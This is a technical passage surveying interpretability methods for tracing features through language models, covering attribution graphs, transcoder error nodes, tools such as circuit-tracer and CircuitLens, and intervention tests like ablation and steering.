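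A list of feature pairs doesn't fully explain the attention weights, because each weight depends on the scores at every position. Suppose a head gives scores of 2, 4 and 2 to positions A, B and C. The softmax gives B a weight of 0.79. If one pair of features contributes 3 to B's score alone, removing it lowers B's weight to 0.16. But if the pair adds 3 to all three scores, removing it leaves the weights unchanged, even though it is still at the top of B's list. A researcher therefore has to compare the scores across positions, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to do this. Many models also build the distance between tokens into the score, which a list of features doesn't capture.

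### Sparse attention features

Reading the pairs is harder when one behaviour is spread over many heads, a problem known as attention superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing an attention layer with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which has many small heads, only a few of them active at a time. Each Lorsa head reads one direction from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction to the current position. Its output is therefore a single number times a fixed vector, like a feature's, and the head can be a node in an attribution graph.

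OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, combines Lorsa with transcoders and calls the result a Complete Replacement Model. According to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Neuronpedia can draw graphs from this kind of model for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, Neuronpedia lists the query and key features that contributed most, individually and in pairs.

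The pairs contain information that the single totals don't. Kamath and colleagues tried a version of the earlier prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue". At the second "Mary", features for "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and aunt-or-uncle features matched each other. The two groups did not interact strongly. A list of single features would include all of these features without showing which ones matched.

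Lorsa makes attention easier to trace, but the trace describes Lorsa's heads, and the original heads may work differently. Such layers can also be hard to train. In notes on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe their own attempt, in which they found heads that seemed to perform induction. Their results were always somewhat messy, most likely, they thought, because the training was poorly optimised.

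*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead trains the language model further so that it uses fewer attention connections between tokens, which leaves fewer to explain. The resulting traces apply to the retrained model.

### Error nodes

A route also ends when it reaches an error node, which represents the part of an MLP's output that the transcoders fail to reconstruct. An error node can contribute to a target, but it has no inputs or description. The researcher can tell from its layer and token position where the missing computation took place, but not what it was.

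The size of the errors is one measure of the gap. In the largest cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a large error may barely affect the target, like the one in the worked example that was perpendicular to the target's encoder vector. They therefore also measured how much of the influence in their graphs came from errors:

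- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. Influential nodes count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the input tokens.

The scores vary from prompt to prompt. On one example prompt, graphs built with 10 million features of each kind had these scores:

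| Transcoders | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are almost equally complete at each step, but the losses compound along a route, and separate transcoders tend to produce longer routes. On a different prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average route had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones. If errors supplied 20% of the input at every step, a route of 2.3 steps would keep $0.8^{2.3}$, or about 60%, of its influence. If errors supplied 22%, a route of 3.7 steps would keep about 40%. Both scores are calculated for the model's output, but a researcher could calculate them for a target feature in the same way. A target in an early layer should usually lose less because its routes are shorter.

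*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. The scores were this high even though the transcoders explained only 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, so much of what they missed had little influence in the graphs. The higher scores don't show that these transcoders are better, because Ameisen and colleagues studied different models and their scores above come from a single prompt.

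Pruning a graph leaves more of the model's computation unexplained. When deleted nodes are counted as errors, a 236-node graph for one acronym prompt had a completeness score of 0.87. With the default pruning threshold, the graph had only 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

Averages can also hide prompts on which the method fails. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what activated the refusal features. The transcoders had probably seen little text like this in training. Such failures matter for safety research, where unusual prompts are often the most important.

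*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that reconstruction errors are partly predictable and that the same kinds of context produce high errors in dictionaries of different sizes. This suggests that dictionaries leave out some things systematically. The survey also describes an experiment in which removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those of attention and MLP layers did less damage. This is a concern for Kamath and colleagues' method, which uses SAEs on the residual stream. They chose these SAEs because the alternatives they tried had larger reconstruction errors overall, and error nodes dominated the attributions.

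The simplest precaution is to check how much of a target's direct input comes from error nodes before interpreting the rest. If error nodes dominate, the named features are only a small part of the explanation.

### Features that matter because they are silent

Standard graphs leave out inactive features, but a feature's inactivity can explain what the model does next. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

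The same gap can hide a cause of an active target. Suppose feature Y would subtract 4 from the target if it were active, and feature X keeps Y at zero. Removing X would activate Y and lower the target, so X helps keep the target active. But Y contributes zero on this prompt, so the graph has no path from X through Y to the target. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image generator, states the underlying assumption that the interactions are linear only while the set of active features stays fixed.

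If a researcher suspects that a particular silent feature matters, they can add it to the graph. Its pre-activation is a sum of contributions, like that of any other feature, but the sum is too low to make it active. The largest negative contributions show what suppressed it. The difficulty is choosing which of tens of millions of inactive features to add.

Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing two prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at the features that were active on at least one of them. This works only if the second prompt activates the missing feature, so the researcher needs some idea of what to look for. They also suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. That would need no second prompt but many more runs of the model.

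### Frozen normalisation

A standard trace also freezes the normalisation divisors, although every component that writes to the residual vector affects them. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), the model divides it by its length, and the target reads only the second coordinate. The target receives 4/5 = 0.8. A component that wrote (3, 0) gets an attribution of zero, but without it the vector would be (0, 4) and the target would receive 4/4 = 1. The component lowered the target's input by 0.2.

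Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this gap in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they compared the attribution to the correct next token with the direct effect of removing the head's output $c$ from the final residual vector $r$. Leaving out some details of the normalisation, the two quantities are

$$\text{attribution} = \frac{c\cdot u}{\sigma(r)}, \qquad \text{direct effect} = \frac{r\cdot u}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{(r-c)\cdot u}{\sigma(r-c)}$$

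where $u$ is the direction that raises the token's logit and $\sigma$ is the divisor. Over 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, the average difference was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%.

This error is large, but it concerns the effect of removing a whole head on a small model's output. The error could be quite different for one feature's effect on another. The attributions still add up to the correct value on the original prompt, so the 49% measures how poorly they predict the effect of removing a head. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen divisors are one reason their graphs predict the direction of an intervention's effect better than its size.

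Baroni and colleagues also replaced the changing divisors in GPT-2 models with constants, one at a time, and trained the models briefly after each step. This reduced the difference between attribution and direct effect to zero. Prediction loss on one set of test texts was only about 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model. However, the gradient estimates of attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, so their errors must come mainly from other sources. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the new models to study the originals, because the internals of the two are similar but not identical.

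## Tools that draw the routes

Most attribution graphs start from the model's output, so a researcher who wants to know what activated an internal feature usually has to find that feature in the graph and trace its inputs backwards. How well this works depends on what the tool calculated for that feature and how much it left out of the graph.

### Transformer Debugger

OpenAI's Superalignment team built *Transformer Debugger* (Mossing, 2024), an interactive tool for small models such as GPT-2 Small, about a year before Ameisen and colleagues published their method. The tool consists of two programs, one that serves the model's activations and one that displays the results.

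The user enters a prompt and a question about it, such as why the model wrote one token rather than another, or why an attention head attended to a particular token. The tool lists the neurons, attention heads and SAE features that contributed most, with automatically written explanations of what activates them. If the server has loaded an SAE, a button switches the display between neurons and SAE features. The user can also change a component's activity and see how this affects the model's behaviour.

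The tool's code also calculates the connections into a chosen neuron or SAE feature. It takes the gradient of the target's activation $t$ with respect to the residual stream $x$ just before it, and multiplies this by the vector $w_s$ that a source adds to the stream. It then scales the result by the target's effect on $L$, the final quantity under study:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial t}\left(\frac{\partial t}{\partial x}\cdot w_s\right)$$

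The formula multiplies each contribution by the target's effect on $L$, which can reverse its sign. In the worked example, features A, B and C contribute 3, 4 and −4 to the target. If raising the target by one unit lowers $L$ by 0.5, the formula gives −1.5, −2 and 2. The order by size is the same, but A and B now have negative values although they help to activate the target. If the target had no effect on $L$, every connection into it would be zero. A researcher who only wants to know what activated the target has to divide by the target's effect on $L$.

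The code separates the inputs that determine where an attention head attends from those that determine what it copies, so users can examine the attention weights that a standard transcoder graph freezes. But it uses gradients in the original model, so its values are only approximate for neurons with a curved response.

### circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia

In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for drawing transcoder graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as Anthropic Fellows, and Decode Research built the online version on Neuronpedia, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

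The user chooses a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain, the library then selects the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. It runs a backward pass from each of these tokens and from the features in the graph, and stores all the direct contributions in one large matrix. After pruning, the graph appears in a browser window with four panes:

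- The first pane shows the whole pruned graph. The user can click on any node and adjust how many nodes are visible.
- The second pane lists the nodes that contribute most to the selected node, and the nodes it contributes to most.
- The third pane describes the selected feature, with the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The user can write a label here.
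- The fourth pane shows a smaller graph of the nodes the user has pinned, with weighted connections between them.

Users can combine pinned nodes with similar roles into a supernode, a single box with its own label. The page's web address stores the pinned nodes and groups, so users can share an annotated graph by copying the address.

On Neuronpedia, a user can pin a node and click "Steer" to change its activity. In the library, the user specifies a feature's layer, token position, number and new value. The library returns the model's new logits and the new activations of the transcoder features, so the user can see how the change affects a target feature as well as the answer.

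One demonstration used Gemma-2-2B and the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Hanna and Piotrowski's team found features for Texas on this prompt and features for California on a similar prompt about Oakland. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The most likely next word changed from "Austin" (44% probability) to "Sacramento" (30%).

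The library works only with models that have a transcoder for every MLP. Hanna and colleagues list ready-made transcoders for the first three model families in the table below, and the library's PyPI download page, *circuit-tracer*, adds the last two.

| Model family | Sizes | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion parameters | Per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer and cross-layer |
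| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | Per-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

Users can add their own transcoders, but they also have to supply the passages that activate each feature most, which the third pane displays. Neuronpedia (2026) reports that the library now also supports Top-K transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active.

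A set of transcoders is often much larger than the model it describes, so the library keeps their decoder vectors on disk until they are needed. This lets Gemma-2-2B fit on a free online GPU with about 15 GB of memory, while larger models need up to 40 GB. Neuronpedia users need no equipment or programming, but when Hanna and colleagues wrote, the site could generate new graphs only for Gemma-2-2B and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3.

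Neuronpedia also displays graphs made elsewhere. According to Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, users can upload a graph from any method or model if the file follows a published format. A researcher with their own code for tracing from a feature can therefore view the resulting graphs in Neuronpedia.

### Starting from a feature instead of a word

In circuit-tracer, a user can click on a feature to trace one step back from it, because the library has already run a backward pass from that feature. Clicking on the strongest input gives the next step. This only works for features in the graph, which the PyPI version limits to 7,500 feature nodes by default, and a long prompt can activate far more features than that.

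Clicking also shows only direct contributions. A source that acts on the chosen feature mainly through other features may be low on the list or missing from it. To rank sources by their total influence, a researcher can take the matrix of direct contributions from the saved graph and apply the influence formula with the chosen feature in place of the output word. This doesn't require another run of the model, as long as the saved graph includes the features that connect the sources to the chosen feature.

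Giving the library a feature as its target would be simpler. Hanna and colleagues document only targets based on the model's output, such as one token's logit or the difference between two tokens' logits. The PyPI page lists a demonstration of custom targets, described as "specific logits or directions". That release comes from a fork, a separate copy of the maintainers' code, so its functions may differ from theirs.

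Neither description mentions selecting a feature directly. A researcher could supply a feature's encoder vector as the direction, but the trace would be right only if the backward pass began at the layer and token position from which the feature is computed. The PyPI page doesn't explain where a custom direction applies. If it applied only after the last layer, the trace would explain how far the model's final vector points in that direction, rather than the feature's activation.

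In a joint review of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind ask what could be learned from graphs that target the activation of a specific feature or the readout of a linear probe. They treat both kinds of target as unexplored. Palit and colleagues have since traced from probes, but a feature is still not a standard starting point in the public tools.

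### What pruning hides

By default, the PyPI version uses the same pruning thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues, 80% for nodes and 98% for connections. These thresholds apply to influence on the output, so pruning can remove important causes of a feature's activation if that feature has little influence on the output.

Suppose a target feature has an influence of 0.05 on the next word and gets 60% of its input from feature P and 40% from feature Q. If P and Q affect the word only through the target, their influences on it are 0.03 and 0.02. If the 80% rule then removes every node below 0.025, it removes Q but keeps P. The display uses the pruned graph, so clicking on the target would show P as its only input. In a graph drawn for the target itself, Q would have an influence of 0.4 and would stay.

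Pruning is most likely to remove the inputs of features that interest a researcher but have little effect on the next word. In the harassment report that Palit and colleagues studied, for example, the model represents toxicity while writing the harmless word "removed". Raising the thresholds brings back some of the lost inputs but makes the graph harder to read. It is safer to look up the target's inputs in the unpruned matrix, which the library can save as a file.

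The published graphs don't all use the same settings. The example code by Hanna and colleagues keeps 95% of the influence through connections, while the annotated Dallas graph they link to has a pruning threshold of 0.6. If a node appears in one graph but not another, the reason may therefore be the settings rather than a difference in the model.

Small graphs can be made by pruning larger ones or by training transcoders with fewer active features. Lindsey and colleagues compared combinations of the two methods on GPT-2 Small and found that, for a given graph size, using both gave the best replacement scores. They suggest training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the rest. The replacement score is based on influence on the output, so the best balance could be different for an internal target.

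What a graph shows also depends on the units it is built from. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show separate "lookup table" features and don't seem to recover this structure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that transcoder training rewards preserving information but not geometry, so a transcoder can "shatter" a smooth structure into many separate features. The resulting graph may predict the model's answer well without showing how those features are related.

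### Grouping and labels

Grouping makes a graph readable, but every group depends on someone's judgement. The annotated Dallas graph has 26 pinned nodes. Its "Texas" box contains six features from layers 4 to 20, all at the token "Dallas". A reader who sees only the box can't tell which of the six has the most influence, or whether one of them activates another.

Grouping can also combine features with different roles. The two green features discussed earlier had almost identical descriptions, but only Feature B affected the answer about grass. If a user put both in a box labelled "green" and suppressed the box, the answer would change and both features would seem responsible. Testing each feature separately would avoid this mistake.

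A label's wording can also leave it unclear what the features represent. Hanna and colleagues traced the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which means "Fact: Michael Jordan plays". One box in the resulting graph groups 13 features under the label "Spanish / non-English text". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values, the model continued in English. This result fits either half of the label, because features for Spanish and features for non-English text in general could both have this effect.

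A language model writes many of the labels, which appear when the user hovers over a node. Neuronpedia's older labelling method relied mainly on the passages that activate a feature. Lin describes a newer method that also uses the tokens the feature promotes and the tokens that come straight after its strongest activations. If the tokens that come after have a pattern, the label is "say" followed by that pattern.

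The older and newer methods gave different labels to one feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. With the older method, even Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers". The newer method labelled it "say 8", because the token after the strongest activation was always "8" in the sampled passages. The promoted tokens did not help, because they were unrelated to the number.

Another feature, 5943 in layer 21, had an older label that mixed locations, political words and code. The new method labelled it "cities", and in the Dallas graph it belongs to a group called "capital cities / say a capital city". Someone reading a graph quickly could infer quite different routes from these three descriptions.

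Neuronpedia used the new labels by default for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma-2-2B. Lin acknowledges that they may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, although he had not yet found an example. They also have a drawback for backward tracing, because a label such as "say 8" describes what a feature predicts rather than what activated it. The label can help a researcher identify a target, but the researcher still has to find the inputs in the trace and the passages.

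### CircuitLens

CircuitLens starts from a chosen feature, so the researcher doesn't have to find that feature in a graph drawn for an output word. Golimblevskaia and colleagues designed it for features that depend on context, because their other method, WeightLens, handles these poorly. CircuitLens runs a backward trace on many texts and produces a written description, whereas circuit-tracer draws a graph for one prompt.

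The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a collection of texts and record the feature's highest activation in each. Select 100 texts that cover the whole range of strengths.
2. In each text, find the token positions that contributed unusually strongly to the feature through an attention head. Hide every other token except the ones on which the feature was active.
3. Let the model continue the text, and mark the new tokens that the feature helped to produce.
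4. Group the texts in which similar upstream features and attention heads contributed to the feature.
5. Ask a language model to describe each group, and then to combine the descriptions into one.

The sampling in the first step keeps weak activations from dominating. CircuitLens divides the activations into 20 bins by strength and gives each activation in a bin of $n$ activations a weight of $1/n^{0.9}$, so the bin's total weight is $n^{0.1}$. This makes a bin with 10,000 weak activations only twice as likely to supply the first text as a bin with ten strong ones, compared with a thousand times as likely under plain random sampling.

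The grouping step compares the sets of contributors in two texts, $S_A$ and $S_B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

CircuitLens measures the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of contributors they share by the number that appear in either text. If each text has three contributors and they share two, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. An attention head counts as shared only if it reads from the same distance back in both texts. CircuitLens ignores contributors that appear in too few texts, and its clustering algorithm leaves out texts that fit no group. Two texts on different subjects can end up in the same group if they activate the feature by the same route.

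Hiding tokens can make a feature easier to interpret, as it did for one in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The passages that activated this feature had something in common within each group, but no pattern was visible across the groups. Showing only the contributing tokens made it clear that the feature responds to things that the text has already mentioned, or that it marks with words such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter".

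The third step can correct a description based only on causes. One feature in layer 21 is active on "on" and on certain verbs, but its main effect is to help the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Finding such effects takes a lot of computation, because each generated token needs a forward and a backward pass. Golimblevskaia and colleagues generated 15 tokens for each text. Early layers rarely affected these tokens directly, and deeper layers mainly influenced the first new token.

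The number of groups per feature varied with depth:

| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Average groups per feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 2.95 |

Features in layer 0 respond mainly to particular tokens, so one group is usually enough. In layer 7, a typical feature has several routes, and a graph for a single prompt would probably show only one of them. However, some groups may be parts of the same route, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues think better settings could reduce this splitting. Layer 12 had the largest share of features for which no text fitted any group.

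A language model scored the descriptions on the same measures used for WeightLens's descriptions. The comparison included Neuronpedia's labels and MaxAct\*, a method that describes a feature from its strongest activations. When CircuitLens used MaxAct\*'s dataset of 2.3 billion tokens, its descriptions scored highest across the layers, especially on the measures of what activates a feature. With only 24 million tokens, it stayed competitive and sometimes beat the methods that used the larger dataset. Adding information from WeightLens made the results depend less on the choice of dataset.

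CircuitLens also produced far fewer descriptions with extremely low clarity, so in many cases the hidden tokens seem to have interfered with the language model's descriptions. This is good evidence that traces improve descriptions of what activates a feature, but weaker evidence that each trace is right, because a description can be useful even if some of the texts behind it are in the wrong group.

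All the methods scored poorly on "faithfulness", which here means how strongly changing a feature affects the output in the way its description implies. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this is partly because a transcoder feature supplies only a small part of what the model writes to the residual stream, and other features can compensate for a change to it. They suggest testing groups of features or whole circuits together.

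Hiding tokens can also remove part of the explanation. CircuitLens treats attention weights as constants, so it may hide a word that affected where a head attended but contributed nothing through the copied vector. Visible tokens can mislead too, because by the middle layers the vector at a token's position contains information from earlier tokens, and the word there may not be the original source.

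### The time it takes to read a graph

Neuronpedia generates a graph in a few seconds, but an experienced circuit tracer needs about two hours to interpret the graph for one prompt, according to an estimate from a Neuronpedia podcast. The reader has to inspect the strongest features, decide what each one means, group them and revise the groups. At that rate, 100 prompts would take about five working weeks. Hanna and colleagues call labelling and grouping "highly manual", and Lindsey and colleagues list automating these steps as an open question.

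One automated method groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. For the Dallas graph, a language model proposes concepts such as Dallas, Texas and "capital", and a person checks the list. The method then records which token activates each feature most in short texts about each concept, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". Features that consistently peak on "Texas" form one group, and those that peak on a word such as "is" just before "Austin" form another, called "Say (Austin)".

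On five prompts, the features it selected had an average replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.70 for the full graphs, and an average completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.90. The selected features therefore retained most of the explained influence. Both scores depend on which nodes are pinned and hardly change if the same nodes are grouped differently, so they are of little use for judging the groups.

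A comparison on a prompt about Michael Jordan gives better evidence for the groups. The features within a group responded to the test prompts more consistently than those in groups based on activation similarity or layer. However, the method had not yet been tested by steering or ablation, and it failed on a French prompt when the test prompts were in English. Adding French test prompts and making some manual corrections improved the result.

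ADAG (Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs), a library from the research organisation Transluce, automates more of the process. It works with the MLP neurons of Llama and Qwen models, so it doesn't need transcoders. The library traces neurons across a dataset, groups those with similar patterns of activation and contribution, and writes a description of each group's inputs and outputs. It then shortens the descriptions to labels and displays them in an adapted version of circuit-tracer's interface, where a researcher can compare them with the underlying traces.

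## Testing a route by changing the model's activations

A route in an attribution graph implies that suppressing an upstream feature will lower the target's activation and that amplifying it will raise it. For an inhibitor, the reverse should happen. To test this, a researcher runs the model twice on the same prompt, changes the upstream feature in one of the runs, and compares the target's values. The attribution also gives the expected size of the change. If the researcher multiplies the source's activation by $M$ and no other feature responds, the target's pre-activation should change by

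$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,A_{s\to t}$$

Setting $M$ to 0 removes the source's contribution, setting it to −1 subtracts the contribution twice, and setting it to 5 adds it four more times.

The graph describes the replacement model, but the test takes place in the original one. As Hanna and Ameisen explain, the researcher changes the transcoder's activations from $z$ to $z'$ and adds the resulting difference to the output of the original MLP:

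$$\Delta = W_{dec}\,(z' - z)$$

Here $W_{dec}$ is the matrix of decoder vectors. Only the difference enters the model, so whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct stays in the MLP's output.

### Types of intervention

Ablation sets a feature to zero to test whether the target depends on it for this prompt. Amplification tests whether more of the feature produces more of the target, and it can reveal a weak mechanism on prompts where the model fails. Swapping suppresses one feature and activates another from a different prompt. For example, replacing Texas features with California features changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Swapping is a more demanding test because almost any damage to the model could make "Austin" less likely, but very little would produce "Sacramento".

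To separate a feature's direct effect from its effect through other features, the researcher changes the feature while holding the others at the values they had in the unchanged run. In the worked example, A contributes 3 to the target directly and 3 through B:

| Change to A | Target if B stays fixed | Target if B can respond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Halved | 2 | 0.5 |
| Doubled | 6.5 | 9.5 |

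Halving A lowers the target by 3 when B is free to change and by 1.5 when B is held fixed, so half of the effect goes through B. Setting A to zero would hide this, because the target can't fall below zero.

### Edges that pass automatically

A test of a single direct edge is almost certain to succeed. The researcher changes the source along its decoder vector and measures the target with its encoder vector, so with the attention weights frozen, the result largely repeats the arithmetic of the trace. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct interactions are confirmed automatically, and that the real test is the effect further along the route.

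Suppose feature A activates feature B, and B activates the target feature. Suppressing A automatically lowers B's measured value. But the target falls by the predicted amount only if the original MLP at B's layer changes its output as B's decoder vector implies. That MLP consists of neurons, not transcoder features, so the prediction can fail.

Cross-layer features complicate the intervention. If a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, the change in layer 2 may itself cause part of the change in layer 3, so adding the feature's vectors at both layers could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs once, hold them fixed through a chosen range of layers, and let the later MLPs respond normally. However, MLPs inside the range can't pass on any further effects. Iterative patching includes those effects by recalculating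 the features layer by layer, but errors can build up with each round of encoding and decoding. The constrained tests also keep the original attention weights, so they can't show whether the intervention changes where the model attends.

An 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Researchers suppressed groups of its features by multiplying their activations by −1. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed those for saying its first letter. The features for saying "DA" weakened when those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" were suppressed, as the graph implied.

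A graph also implies that some features should not respond when others are suppressed. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku had one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route and left the size routes mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. When they suppressed the features for approximate size, the last-digit route was unaffected.

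These tests are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, checked the direction of the effect, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Choosing layers this way makes a test more likely to succeed, so a fair control would apply the same search to randomly chosen features.

### Planning features in Qwen-3

The Qwen-3 experiments of April 2026 combine several of these tests. Hanna and Ameisen wanted to know whether a model writes "an" because it is already preparing to write a word such as "accountant". They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an", and five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

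The researchers counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and met one of two conditions. Either it promoted the expected noun or the beginning of that noun, or the noun appeared in at least five of the ten passages that activated the feature most. They set these features' activations to zero where a model chose the right article and multiplied them by five where it chose the wrong one.

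Where "an" was correct, zeroing the planning features made it less likely and amplifying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a". This fits the idea that "a" is the default and that a model needs information about the coming noun mainly to override it. Amplification also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often fail at the task. When these models failed on "an", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded, so the mechanism seems to exist in them but is often too weak.

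An "accountant" feature could affect the article directly, with no intermediate step, if its decoder vector happened to point towards the token "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with the model's other features frozen. Zeroing then did less harm, and amplification made the correct article less likely as often as it made it more likely. Direct effects therefore can't explain the result, and much of the effect must pass through later features, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

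### What random controls add

Any large change to the residual stream can disturb a model, so a drop in performance after an ablation doesn't show that the researcher chose the right features. For each prompt, Hanna and Ameisen also changed the same number of randomly selected features that were active at the same position. Zeroing these occasionally reduced performance, but multiplying them by five didn't improve it. The improvement from amplifying planning features is therefore more convincing than the drop from zeroing them, because a random disturbance is much more likely to break a correct answer than to fix a wrong one.

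The comparison would be stricter if the controls were about as active as the suspected cause, because zeroing a weak feature changes little whatever it represents. In a trace to an internal target, the best controls would also have little influence on the target. Recording the activations of some unrelated features helps too, because if these fall as much as the target's, the intervention has probably damaged the model in general.

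### Other tests of planning

The planning result held for a second grammatical choice. After a sentence in which two cats become one, the model has to continue "Now, there" with "is" or "are". Changing the planning features again affected only the less common form, "is". The interventions did almost nothing for the Spanish articles "el" and "la", mainly because there were few active planning features to suppress or amplify. The Spanish result is therefore weak evidence about the route.

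A test with Chinese measure words shows how an intervention can reveal a step missing from the graph. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen took ten sentences that call for different measure words and swapped planning features between every pair. The expected measure word appeared in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in the larger models. With the other features frozen, the effects were about half as large, so intermediate steps must have produced the rest. But the graphs often contained no feature for outputting a particular measure word, so the original MLPs were probably performing a step that the transcoders had missed.

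Swapping can also support one part of an explanation and contradict another. At the end of the first line of rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a different rhyme by 7, values they had found by manual search. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is fairly high because even the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes only about 60% of the time. The features therefore influence the rhyme. If the model had also built the whole line around the new rhyme, the words leading up to it should have made that rhyme more likely. But with steering on, the model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the steered ones.

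The couplet experiments also tested a route through attention, which a graph with frozen attention weights can't explain. Certain features become active near the end of a line and seem to make the model attend to the end of the previous line, where it picks up the rhyme. In couplets that had all rhymed before the intervention, setting these features to −5 times their values cut rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Hanna and Ameisen then left the features alone and redirected five attention heads away from the end of the first line. Rhyming also fell, but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features, so these heads seem to account for part of the effect.

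In another experiment, probes on the last token of a prompt could predict fairly well which animal some models would introduce in the next sentence of a story. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all of that token's activations, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. That animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the original animal didn't change. The models hardly used the information the probes had found, at least at that position.

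### How closely the replacement model follows the original

The full replacement model runs without error corrections, so mistakes in one layer alter the input to the next. Ameisen and colleagues compared the replacement model's most likely next token with the original model's. Their best cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the replacement model built from it gave the same token as the original on about half of the prompts. They excluded the easiest cases by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

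In attribution graphs, the error corrections guarantee that the replacement model matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Suppose the original model recognised "New York" from the word "York", while the transcoder's "New York" feature responded to the word "New". The two would agree on every text in which the words appear together, but the graph would show the wrong cause.

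Suppressing a feature for "New" would lower the measured value of the "New York" feature, because that feature's encoder vector responds to "New". The mistake would become visible only further downstream, where the original model would continue to process the city's name as before. A researcher tracing an internal feature should therefore check whether the target feature's effects change as well as its measured value.

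Ameisen and colleagues set each source to zero across three layers, starting with its own, and recorded how much the downstream features changed. The correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier is between these measured effects and the predicted influence. Few pairs had a large predicted influence but no effect, or a small predicted influence but a large effect. However, they compared absolute values, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graphs correctly predicted which features would rise and which would fall. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because influence includes direct edges.

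They also made a broader comparison by applying the same change to the original model and the corrected replacement. The change was a random vector, a feature's encoder vector, or a change to an upstream feature. If $\Delta$ is the resulting difference in the original's activations and $\hat\Delta$ the difference in the replacement's, their agreement in direction is

$$\cos(\Delta, \hat\Delta) = \frac{\Delta \cdot \hat\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert\hat\Delta\rVert}$$

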